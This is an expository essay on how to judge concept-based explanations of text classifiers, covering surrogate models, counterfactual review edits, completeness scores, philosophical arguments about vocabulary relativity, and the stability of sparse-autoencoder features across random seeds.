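Two surrogate models each reproduce 74% of the variation in the predictor's outputs, but an apology lowers the rating in the first and raises it in the second. The analysts choose this review: "Superb pasta at a fair price, but it took an hour to arrive. The manager apologised." The predictor gives it 3.7 stars, while the surrogates give it 4.0 and 3.1. The analysts then edit the review in four ways.

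| Edit | Surrogate with value | Surrogate with wait | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the apology | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change "a fair price" to "an absurd price" | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Change "superb" to "bland" | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Pasta arrives in ten minutes, no apology | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The surrogate that uses "wait" correctly predicts the effect of editing the apology, while the one that uses "value" correctly predicts the effect of editing the price. The pasta edit doesn't distinguish between them because both predict the same change. Their average errors over the four edits are similar, at 0.38 and 0.30, but these averages depend on which edits the analysts try. Without the price edit, the surrogate that uses "wait" would have made no errors.

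The weight of an apology has the wrong sign because the list omits waiting. In this collection, 80% of the reviews that mention an apology also complain of a long wait, compared with 20% of the rest. The predictor adds 0.5 for an apology and subtracts 1.5 for a wait, so a surrogate without the waiting concept gives an apology a weight of 0.5 − 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4. A surrogate with all four concepts predicts every change in the table correctly, so the best response to the test is to combine the lists.

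In a real predictor, an apology might matter only after a long wait, so the analysts should make the same edit in many reviews and look at the spread of the changes as well as the average. They should also run the predictor on paraphrases that change no concept. If paraphrasing alone typically changes the output by 0.3, a change of 0.3 after editing a concept is weak evidence that the concept has an effect.

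### What tests against edited texts have found

Abraham and colleagues used CEBaB to make the first large comparison of this kind for text. One of the methods they tested, S-Learner, is a surrogate model built on concept scores. It uses a classifier to score each review on food, service, ambiance and noise, then a logistic regression to approximate the predictor's output from those scores.

The simple baseline that beat most of the methods doesn't fit any weights. To predict the predictor's output if rude service became friendly, it finds another diner's review with friendly service and the same scores on the other three aspects, and uses the output for that review as its estimate.

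The predictor outputs five probabilities, one for each star rating, and the L2 error is the straight-line distance between the predicted and real changes in those probabilities. For scale, going from certainty about one star to certainty about five is a change of √2, or about 1.41. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) report an L2 error of 0.74 for both the best method for BERT in the original comparison and their own version of S-Learner. Their version had higher errors than the best earlier methods when they measured only the direction of the change (0.63 against 0.59) or only its size (0.54 against 0.44).

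The comparison was somewhat uneven because three of the methods that did poorly, including CausaLM, received neither the direction of the edit nor the review's concept scores. But S-Learner had both, and its errors were still large. In Gao and Chen's experiments, a similar surrogate with one of the four aspects missing had an error of 1.10 for BERT. This suggests that omitting an aspect increases the error substantially, although differences between the two studies may account for part of the gap.

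Wu and colleagues wanted to know how much better an explanation could be if it learned from edits. Their causal proxy model starts as a copy of the predictor. In one version, they add a marker such as "service becomes positive" to the original review and train the copy to give the predictor's output for the edited review. In the other, they reserve part of the copy's internal vector for each concept. To simulate better service, they replace the service part with the same part from a review that praises the service.

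With 19,684 pairs based on human edits, both versions reduced the L2 error for BERT to 0.45. With pairs of different diners' reviews that matched on the other aspects, the version with markers had an error of 0.63. Adding the human edits to S-Learner's training data reduced its error only from 0.74 to 0.73.

More data therefore barely improved the concept weights. One likely reason is that S-Learner must predict the same change for any two reviews with the same four scores, even if the rest of the text differs. The proxy uses the whole review, so it can predict that better service will have a large effect in one review and a small effect in another. However, it doesn't provide a short list of weights, and it can predict effects only for the concepts in its training edits.

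The comparison also favours the proxies in one respect. They calculate a change by subtracting the predictor's real output for the original review from their predicted rating of the edited one, so, as with MCCE, the test only measures how well they predict the edited review's rating. S-Learner subtracts its own output for the original review. In a further test, the proxies explained their own outputs even better than the predictor's, and they classified reviews about as well as the predictor did. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the predictor with the proxies, but that would mean explaining a different predictor.

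Instead of training a proxy, an analyst can run the predictor on an edited review written by a language model. Wu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, using human edits as examples in the prompt. For RoBERTa, the L2 error was 0.48, compared with 0.77 for S-Learner with the same human edits. The choice of examples made a large difference for an LSTM, an older type of network, where the error was 0.49 with human edits and 0.76 with matched reviews. Current language models write far better than GPT-3, but the analyst still has to specify which concepts they should leave unchanged.

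In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model with the concept to change and the related concepts to keep fixed. They tested 24 concept changes from CEBaB on five predictors and found that the generated edits explained the predictors well. Averaging over several edits of the same review improved the results further. They also trained a network to find existing reviews that could replace the edits, which was up to 1,000 times faster than generating them.

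Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the first change's true average effect is larger. They also prove that no method using only ordinary texts and outputs is order-faithful in every situation, a result that applies directly to rival concept lists. For any such method, they construct a second situation, with a hidden confounder and a different predictor, in which the data are the same but the true order of the effects is reversed. The method gives the same ranking in both situations, so it is wrong in at least one of them, and adding more reviews of the same kind can't fix this.

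They prove that approximate edits, by contrast, always give the right order if the predictor's output for such edits is correct on average. A language model breaks this assumption if, whenever it edits a review to describe worse service, it also makes the review angrier.

### A test with known rules

CEBaB has only four concepts, and its reviews are short. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces three datasets with at least eight concepts each and texts averaging more than 300 words. The texts are interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants.

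The researchers wrote rules for how the concepts influence one another. In the job applications, for example, gender influences education and work experience. They drew values for all the concepts from these rules, and GPT-4o wrote a text to match the values, using a template and a short profile of the invented author. To make the counterfactual, they changed one concept, recalculated every concept that depends on it, and had GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same template and profile. This produced 3,247 pairs of texts.

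The table shows results for five of the eight explanation methods, averaged over the predictors and datasets on which each was tested. The error combines three distances, including L2. Order-faithfulness is based on how often a method correctly predicts which of two concept changes has the larger effect, and guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
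| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from internal vectors | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The researchers tested the last method only on the symptom posts and open models. The best method had an error of 0.16 for DeBERTa, a predictor trained on the same task, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, which was not. A matching network seems to work best when it resembles the predictor.

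Language-model edits did better than matching on CEBaB but worse on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, who wrote CEBaB's reference texts, while an edit in LIBERTy must follow the rules that generated the data. The two benchmarks also measure different effects. Changing an applicant's gender in LIBERTy can also change their education and work experience, and the measured effect includes those changes. An edit changes gender alone, so its effect is a better check on a concept weight when education and experience are also on the concept list.

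None of the eight methods fits concept weights, so LIBERTy doesn't yet show how well such surrogates would do. It does show that a ranking can miss an influential concept. Work experience, education and race had the largest true effects on GPT-4o's judgements of job applicants, but the best matching method's top three were education, work experience and age. An auditor who relied on it might have overlooked race.

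### How edits can mislead

An edit may change several concepts at once, and many of CEBaB's edits were heavy rewrites. If a review ends with "never again", an editor who turns awful food into superb food will probably change the ending as well. Scoring the edited text on both lists shows changes in the listed concepts but misses others, such as added length or formality. It helps to have two people write the same edit separately. If the predictor's output differs between their versions, something other than the intended concept is affecting it.

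The vocabulary also influences which edits people try. The analysts with the pasta review edited the price, the food, the wait and the apology because these were on their lists. If the predictor also counts exclamation marks, both surrogates could pass every test even though neither accounts for them. Analysts can look for such influences by finding reviews that have identical scores on both lists but very different outputs, much as Text Bottleneck Models do. They can then read these reviews to see how they differ, and edit those features.

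Some edits produce texts unlike the predictor's usual inputs. To separate waiting from apologies, an editor might have the pasta arrive in ten minutes and leave the manager's apology in place. The manager now apologises for no apparent reason, so the predictor's output for the edited review may be a poor guide to its behaviour on normal reviews. This problem is worst for concepts that almost always occur together, which are also the ones that most need an edit to separate them.

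Matching uses only existing texts, so it avoids strange ones, but two diners' reviews differ in many ways besides the concept of interest. Editing and matching have different weaknesses, so a result is more convincing if both support it.

### What completeness measures

A completeness score tests whether a list leaves out something the predictor needs, without requiring anyone to guess what it is. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define it as

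completeness = (best accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of predictor − accuracy of guessing)

To find the best accuracy, they train a small network to convert the concept scores back into an internal vector of the predictor, which the predictor's remaining layers turn into a label. A completeness of 1 means the scores are enough to match the predictor's accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing.

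Accuracy here refers to the true labels, so an analyst comparing surrogates should measure agreement with the predictor's outputs instead.

Yeh and colleagues tested their method on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four automatically discovered concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. The first two concepts are mostly negative and the last two mostly positive. The most frequent words for the first include "worst", "awful" and "waste", and those for the fourth include "excellent" and "wonderful". Although nearly complete, the set does little more than separate negative phrases from positive ones, which is close to restating the label.

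Yeh and colleagues also measured each concept's importance by its average contribution to completeness when added to the other concepts. The second concept scored 0.306 and the first 0.280. They then added five typical phrases for a concept to the end of every test review. Phrases for the first concept lowered the average output from 0.516 to 0.103, while those for the second lowered it only to 0.364, so the two tests rank the concepts in opposite orders. They suggest that the second concept helps detect mildly negative reviews, which would make it useful for completeness even if its phrases change the output less.

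Concepts can matter to a predictor even when their completeness score is low. In one of the paper's examples, a predictor outputs 1 if an odd number of concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. If the list omits one concept, the others don't help predict the output, so completeness is 0 even though the predictor uses every concept on the list.

### Why a complete list can still be the wrong one

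Completeness can't choose between two vocabularies that express the same space, such as food and service on one list and overall praise and service on the other. If T converts the first pair of scores, c, into the second pair, c′, then any mapping g from the first pair has an exact equivalent for the second:

g(c) = g(T⁻¹(c′))

The best possible accuracy is therefore the same for both lists. T doesn't have to be linear, because the definition allows any mapping from scores to internal vectors.

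The concept names don't affect the score either. Enough random scores, such as the earlier "pizza" and "ladder", can have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under very strict assumptions, principal components maximise a score closely related to completeness. These components are the directions in which the internal vectors vary most, and they need not be meaningful to people.

A label proxy can do better than the concept the predictor actually uses. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula for the main part of the score, before the adjustment for guessing, when there is one concept and both the concept and the output are +1 or −1:

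½ + ½ × (|average output if c = +1| × share of texts with c = +1 + |average output if c = −1| × share with c = −1)

Suppose that half the outputs are favourable and that the predictor responds only to food, but the scorer gets the food verdict wrong in 10% of both favourable and unfavourable reviews. The average output is then 0.8 when the food score is +1 and −0.8 when it is −1, so the formula gives ½ + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9. If "the reviewer is dissatisfied" is true of exactly the reviews with unfavourable outputs, the average output is −1 when it is true and +1 when it is false, so the formula gives 1. An analyst who chose the more complete list would therefore choose dissatisfaction.

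Deleting concepts is another way to measure completeness. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a comparison of image models, tracks how accuracy falls as concepts are deleted. On bird pictures, accuracy fell most sharply for bottleneck models with hard scores and least for a model that represents each concept with a vector. *CBM-Bench* attributes this to hard-scored models relying on a few concepts with little leakage, while the others spread information about the label across many. If that is right, a deleted concept may have been important even if accuracy barely falls. The same should apply to soft scores for text.

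### Adding concepts until little is left unexplained

Bhan and colleagues use a form of completeness to decide how many concepts a text classifier needs. Their system, CT-CBM, turns an existing classifier into a concept bottleneck model. A small language model labels the topics in each text, and the system groups similar topics into candidate concepts. It prioritizes concepts that matter for the classification and are easy to detect in the classifier's internal vectors. The first selection must cover at least 99% of the training texts.

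CT-CBM then trains two versions of the bottleneck. One predicts only from the concepts, while the other has an extra connection that lets any information in the internal vector reach the prediction. CT-CBM adds concepts until the first version achieves at least 95% of the second's performance, then discards the extra connection.

The table shows results for BERT-based classifiers. The rivals, C3M and Concept Bottleneck LLMs, used the same number of concepts as each other in every collection.

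| Collection | BERT accuracy | CT-CBM accuracy | Concepts in CT-CBM | Concepts in rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (AG News) | 91.0% | 90.6% | 12 | 41 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 99.4% | 99.5% | 18 | 63 |
| Contract clauses (Ledgar) | 95.6% | 96.1% | 13 | 78 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 15 | 57 |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 92.7% | 14 | 68 |

Short lists gave nearly the same accuracy as BERT in four of the five collections, and 12 to 18 concepts are much easier for a reader to manage than 78. CT-CBM also detected its concepts more accurately than its rivals. On film genres, its F1 score for concept detection was 84.5%, compared with 68.7% for C3M. But CT-CBM favours concepts that are easy to detect, so some of this advantage comes from leaving out the difficult ones. A difficult concept, such as sarcasm, may still affect the original classifier.

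On the medical abstracts, CT-CBM's stopping rule accepted the concept list as complete even though the model's accuracy was six percentage points below BERT's. The rule compares a version of CT-CBM that uses only the concepts with one that also has the extra connection, and the second version had presumably lost accuracy too. Bhan and colleagues don't report completeness relative to the original classifier. To explain that classifier, an analyst could fit both versions to its outputs instead of the true labels and use its behaviour as the standard.

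Bhan and colleagues also edited texts to see how the finished model would respond. In one news item, replacing "stock" with "man" changed the predicted topic from business to sport. The concept scores switched from "Financial terms related to money" to "Acronyms/initials", although the edit added no acronym or initials. The list had passed the completeness test, but this edit showed that at least one score didn't match its concept's name.

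## Is every explanation relative to a vocabulary?

When the two surrogates conflicted about apologies in the pasta review, running the predictor on edited texts showed which one was right. Some philosophical arguments seem to imply that even this result depends on a choice of words. The weak claim is that concept weights depend on the concept list, and the example with food, service and overall praise is enough to establish it. The strong claim is that no explanation of a predictor is better than another except relative to some vocabulary.

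### Minnesotan and Arizonan weather

The best-known argument for something like the strong claim concerns false theories. Scientists often judge that one false theory is closer to the truth than another, and in 1974 the philosopher Pavel Tichý suggested measuring closeness by counting errors. David Miller replied that the count depends on the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness illustrates his argument with weather that can be hot or not, rainy or not, and windy or not. Miller calls weather "Minnesotan" when it is hot if and only if it is rainy, and "Arizonan" when it is hot if and only if it is windy.

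Suppose the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy, and therefore also Minnesotan and Arizonan. The table shows three false theories in both languages.

| Theory | In the usual words | Errors | In Miller's words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| B | Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | Not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
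| C | Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Theory A is the best of the three in one language and the worst in the other. Logic alone does not favour either language. Miller's words may seem artificial because he defines them using "hot", "rainy" and "windy", but someone who grew up with his words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

The same reversal happens with concept weights. The earlier predictor computes 2 × food + 1 × service, which equals 2 × overall praise − 1 × service. Suppose one surrogate has weights of 3 for food and 2 for service, so both are wrong, and another has 3 and 1, so only the food weight is wrong. With overall praise and service as the concepts, the first surrogate's weights are 3 and −1, with one error, and the second's are 3 and −2, with two. An analyst who ranks surrogates by the number of wrong weights will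 therefore prefer a different surrogate in each vocabulary.

Their predictions about edited reviews do not change with the vocabulary. Each edit in the next table changes a verdict from bad to good or from good to bad.

| Edit | Predictor | First surrogate | Second surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better food | +4 | +6 | +6 |
| Better service | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Better food and service | +6 | +10 | +8 |
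| Better food, worse service | +2 | +2 | +4 |

A defender of the strong claim can correctly reply that vocabulary can affect which surrogate looks better on average, because people tend to test the edits that are simple in their own vocabulary. The second surrogate does better if we change one aspect at a time, but the first is exactly right about the last edit, which changes service while keeping overall praise fixed. This is a good reason to report errors edit by edit. But the first surrogate is wrong about better service in any vocabulary, and the predictor's own formula is better than both surrogates because it is right about all four edits in either wording.

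Tichý answered Miller by denying that the two languages say the same things. In the usual words, the true weather and theory A are neighbours because they differ in only one respect, whereas in Miller's words they differ in three. If a possibility is partly defined by its neighbours, the two descriptions of theory A describe different possibilities, so the two counts don't contradict each other. The weight of "service" is similarly ambiguous until we specify which of the two lists it belongs to. The encyclopedia raises the concern that Tichý's answer leaves speakers of the two languages with no common standard. Analysts of a text predictor are better off, because both lists describe the same texts and the predictor gives each text one output.

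### Grue and concepts that fail on new texts

Nelson Goodman's puzzle is about prediction rather than distance from the truth. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first predicts that an emerald first examined after the date will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. Goodman answered that "green" is more entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. Many philosophers find this unsatisfying, because a habit of using a word doesn't explain why the next prediction that uses it should be right.

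Suppose every review in a collection has fewer than 300 words. Let "grood" be true of a review if it praises the food in fewer than 300 words or criticises the food in 300 words or more. "Grood" and "praises the food" then have the same score on every review in the collection, so they get the same weight and fidelity, but they differ on every longer review that takes a side on the food.

An analyst can run the predictor on long reviews now, whereas Goodman's emerald collector must wait for the date to pass. A version of "grood" that depends on the day someone wrote the review is even easier to rule out, since a fixed predictor's output can't depend on a date that isn't in the text. However, there will always be some kind of text the analyst hasn't tried, and a grue-like concept that differs only on that kind will fit all the evidence. Tests can eliminate any particular rival, but the analyst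 still has to assume that the predictor doesn't suddenly behave differently just outside the range of the tests.

Less strange vocabularies can also fail on new cases. In the robot experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues, a list of six shapes of feet suited the training pictures but did much worse than "pointy feet" on new shapes. Predicates that fit equally well can therefore differ measurably on new cases, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim.

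### Why four stars rather than five?

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the words of the question don't settle what it asks. Three things do:

- the topic, which is the fact to be explained
- the contrast class, which is the set of alternatives to it
- the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason

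We can ask why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, or why he ate it rather than refusing it. The topic is the same, but Eve's offer of an apple answers the first question, while the second is about his motives. The relevance relation can vary too. "Why does the blood circulate?" can be about the heart's pumping or the body's need for oxygen.

This accounts for some disagreements between concept lists. CEBaB's four-star review describes excellent lobster and a rude waiter. The waiter's rudeness explains why the rating is four stars rather than five, and the lobster explains why it is four rather than two. An analyst who lists only service can explain the first contrast, and one who lists only food can explain the second. Both explanations are correct, so there is no point in arguing about which gives the real reason. A concept weight doesn't show which contrast it explains. This is one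 reason the weight of praise for the food changed when the analyst chose a different baseline.

Answers to the same question can still be better or worse. Van Fraassen compares them by how likely they are to be true, by how strongly they favour the topic over its alternatives, and by whether another answer makes them irrelevant. His example of the last test is a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Within each department the rates were about the same, but women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. If Janet applied to study history, her choice of department "screens off" her sex, meaning that once we know the department, learning that she is a woman doesn't change our estimate of her chance of admission.

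The test works on the earlier predictor that uses only the food verdict, even though the service verdict nearly always agrees with it. Once we know that the food verdict is good, the output is certain to be favourable, and the service verdict adds nothing. If we know only that the service verdict is good, the output still depends on the food verdict. Food therefore screens off service, but not the reverse, so food better explains why a review got a favourable output.

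Van Fraassen has less confidence in these criteria than in the rest of his theory, and gives no formula for combining them. He also applies screening off only between answers that are relevant to the question, so if an analyst decides that only service counts as relevant, food can't screen it off. In 1987, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected more generally that the theory has no adequate way to restrict the relevance relation. Service is a good reason for the predictor's output if the relation is "tends to occur with the output", but not if it is "changes the output when edited alone". The replies to relativism by Lewis and Woodward can be read as attempts to supply the missing restriction.

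### Natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, observes that any collection of things, however arbitrary, defines a property. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties, and "properties carve reality at the joints – and everywhere else as well". He argues that a small minority of properties are natural, meaning that they make things resemble each other and give them their causal powers. On this view, "green" is more natural than "grue", and "rainy" more natural than "Minnesotan".

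One of Lewis's arguments applies almost directly to concept lists. Lewis thinks the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever true theory best combines simplicity and informativeness. But any theory can be made trivially simple. Given a complicated theory S, we can define a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where S is true and to nothing in other worlds. The single axiom "everything is F" then has the same content as S. Simplicity is therefore useless for comparing theories unless the vocabulary they can use is restricted, and Lewis restricts it to words for perfectly natural properties.

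An analyst could use the same trick by defining a concept "starry", whose score is whatever rating the predictor gives. The surrogate "1 × starry" has one concept and perfect fidelity but explains nothing. The concept "the reviewer is dissatisfied" has the same problem to a lesser degree. Anyone who compares explanations by length and fidelity needs to decide which concepts are eligible before seeing which explanation scores best.

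Natural properties are less help in choosing between ordinary lists. Lewis's best examples come from physics, such as the properties that distinguish kinds of quark, and he doubts that there are genuine universals even for colours or humility. He allows that properties can be natural to a lesser degree, but "the review praises the food" and "the review is positive overall" are both far from physics, and nobody has a method for measuring which is more natural. Some philosophers also doubt that Lewis's theory needs natural properties at all. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* compares versions of his account of laws that do without them, and modifies his accounts of causation, counterfactuals and reference in the same way.

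Which words are natural can also affect which theory the evidence favours. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. If "rainy" is one of the natural words, this favours theory A over theory B, since A gets the rain right and B doesn't. If Miller's words are the natural ones, it may not. So we need a way to tell which words are natural. The Stanford entry suggests checking whether the properties enter into genuine causal relations. For a text predictor, that means changing the text and seeing what happens.

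### What an analyst can change

James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation should show how the outcome would differ if an intervention changed its causes. Making a tower taller lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by waiting for sunset doesn't make the tower taller, so the height explains the shadow and not the reverse. For concept weights, this means that food explains an output if changing what a review says about food would change the output, and editing tests measure this effect.

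Interventions need a vocabulary too. Canizales and colleagues look for contrastive explanations of an image classifier, which are the smallest sets of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. For some pictures of ships, erasing the positive score for "bay" and the negative score for "countryside" together is enough. They define erasing a concept as setting its score to zero while keeping every other score in the vocabulary the same. Adding a concept to the vocabulary therefore changes what erasing the others means. They also note that in practice, erasing a concept may disturb others that it should leave alone.

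An instruction such as "improve the service" is ambiguous too, because it doesn't specify what should stay the same. But once someone has written the new review, anyone can run the predictor on it and get the same number, even without having seen the concept list.

The main reason to reject the strong claim that every explanation is relative to a vocabulary is that the predictor's response to a given text doesn't depend on the vocabulary. Changing the vocabulary can change only a concept's weight, rank and sign. A surrogate that predicts a rise where the output falls is wrong, and translating it into other concepts produces the same wrong prediction.

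The weak claim still holds. When the two explanations are re-descriptions of each other, no experiment on the predictor's outputs can show that overall praise is a truer concept than food, or the reverse. Explanations that are wrong about different edits, like the two surrogates above, may also have no overall ranking until someone decides which edits matter most.

### New words for a model's concepts

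If human vocabularies cause these problems, perhaps researchers should take their concepts from the model. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that machines' concepts differ from people's and that researchers need new words for them. For example, a network's concept of positive sentiment may only partly overlap with the human one. Calling both "sentiment" encourages researchers to mistake one for the other, while a new word reminds them that they don't yet know what the network's concept means.

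Their best evidence that such concepts exist comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters could learn the concepts, which were new to them.

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate the idea by adding a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model. They train only the vector that represents the new word, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent. The training data are pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contain the word.

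The first word concerns length. When Gemma was asked to "ensure" that its answer had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, it never complied on the test instructions. When the new word replaced "ensure", many more answers had the right length. The second word asks for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found the right number. Random guessing has a 69% chance after ten guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

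Both of these words carry a human concept to the machine, so they are tools for control. Only the third carries a concept from the machine to people. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. Across 50 samples of each kind, the average score was 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" and 3.2 for "extremely not".

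The third word revealed something about Gemma's preferences by producing examples that people then described in ordinary English, as effusive answers and refusals. But by itself, the new word is close to Lewis's predicate F. It means roughly "what Gemma scores highly", so it can't explain why Gemma scores something highly. Comparing it with the ordinary word "good" would also help show how much the new word adds.

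Hewitt and colleagues discuss the objection that existing words are sufficient. They accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but they expect the description to be long, and point out how awkward conversation would be without the word "house". This is a good argument for abbreviations but a weaker one for the claim in the paper's title, because a reader who meets a new word in a list of concept weights still needs the long description, or many examples, to understand the weight. Hewitt and colleagues also consider the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts. They reply that superhuman systems are more likely to widen the gap between their concepts and ours, as the chess example suggests.

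New words would be useful as labels that don't mislead. In one of the tests by Bhan and colleagues, the score named "Acronyms/initials" rose after an edit that added neither. A made-up name would not have misled anyone about that score, but it wouldn't have told anyone what the score responds to either. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words don't solve the problem of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

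### Features that change with the random seed

The most common way to get a vocabulary from the model itself is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions are called features, and researchers name them by looking at the texts that activate them. With h for the internal vector, the calculation is

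z = σ(W₁h + b₁), then ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each entry of z measures how active one feature is, and σ sets most of the entries to zero. The columns of W₂ are the features' directions, and training makes the rebuilt vector ĥ as close to h as possible.

If these features were the model's own concepts, we would expect every training run to find the same ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. The data came in the same order each time, so the runs differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

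On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Much longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. The type of autoencoder mattered more, as these selected results show.

| How the autoencoder limits active features | Active features | Variation reproduced | Unstable | Stable |
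|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Keeps the 64 largest | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Keeps the 80 largest | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| Learned thresholds | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Since the language model is the same in every row, the share of unstable features can't be a property of the model alone.

The unstable features matter less than the stable ones. Removing unstable features had a much smaller effect on the rebuilt vectors and on GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many because they were less active. Unstable features also tend to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

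The individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same region of the internal space in every run. The main directions of that region in one run approximated the region in other runs well. Some overlap between runs would occur by chance, because the region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space.

An artificial example shows how this can happen. The researchers made 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. They summed random groups of eight features and trained autoencoders on the sums. The 80 general features reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane did so only about 25% of the time. A point in a plane can be the sum of many pairs of directions, so the data don't determine which pair produced it. Different runs can therefore find the same plane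 but learn different directions within it, just as two analysts can describe the same plane of outputs using food and service or overall praise and service.

This supports the weak claim even for concepts that come from the model, but it doesn't support the strong one, because about half the features are stable and account for most of the dictionaries' performance. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way. They also cite Leask and colleagues, who found that features change with the size of the dictionary and concluded that features are not the basic units of a model. Agreement between seeds can't answer that objection, since all 96 dictionaries were the same size.

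Stability is still a useful check, because plausible names are easy to find. When the researchers trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random parameters, some features still got high scores for how well their descriptions fitted. But the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, so comparing seeds revealed a problem that the description scores did not.

But a stable feature may not mean exactly the same thing in each run. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 allows matching features to be about 45 degrees apart. If food and service were two directions at right angles with the same length, overall praise would lie halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. Overall praise would therefore count as the food feature reappearing, even though replacing food with overall praise reversed the sign of service's weight. An analyst who fits concept weights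 to such features should repeat the fit with dictionaries from several seeds. Where the weights differ, the analyst should report the combined effect of the features that share a region.

The same caution applies to coining words. A new word for an unstable feature would name a direction that the next run probably won't contain. A word for the whole region would last longer, but it would be less specific, as "colour" is less specific than "red", and a reader would still need to know where in the region the text fell.
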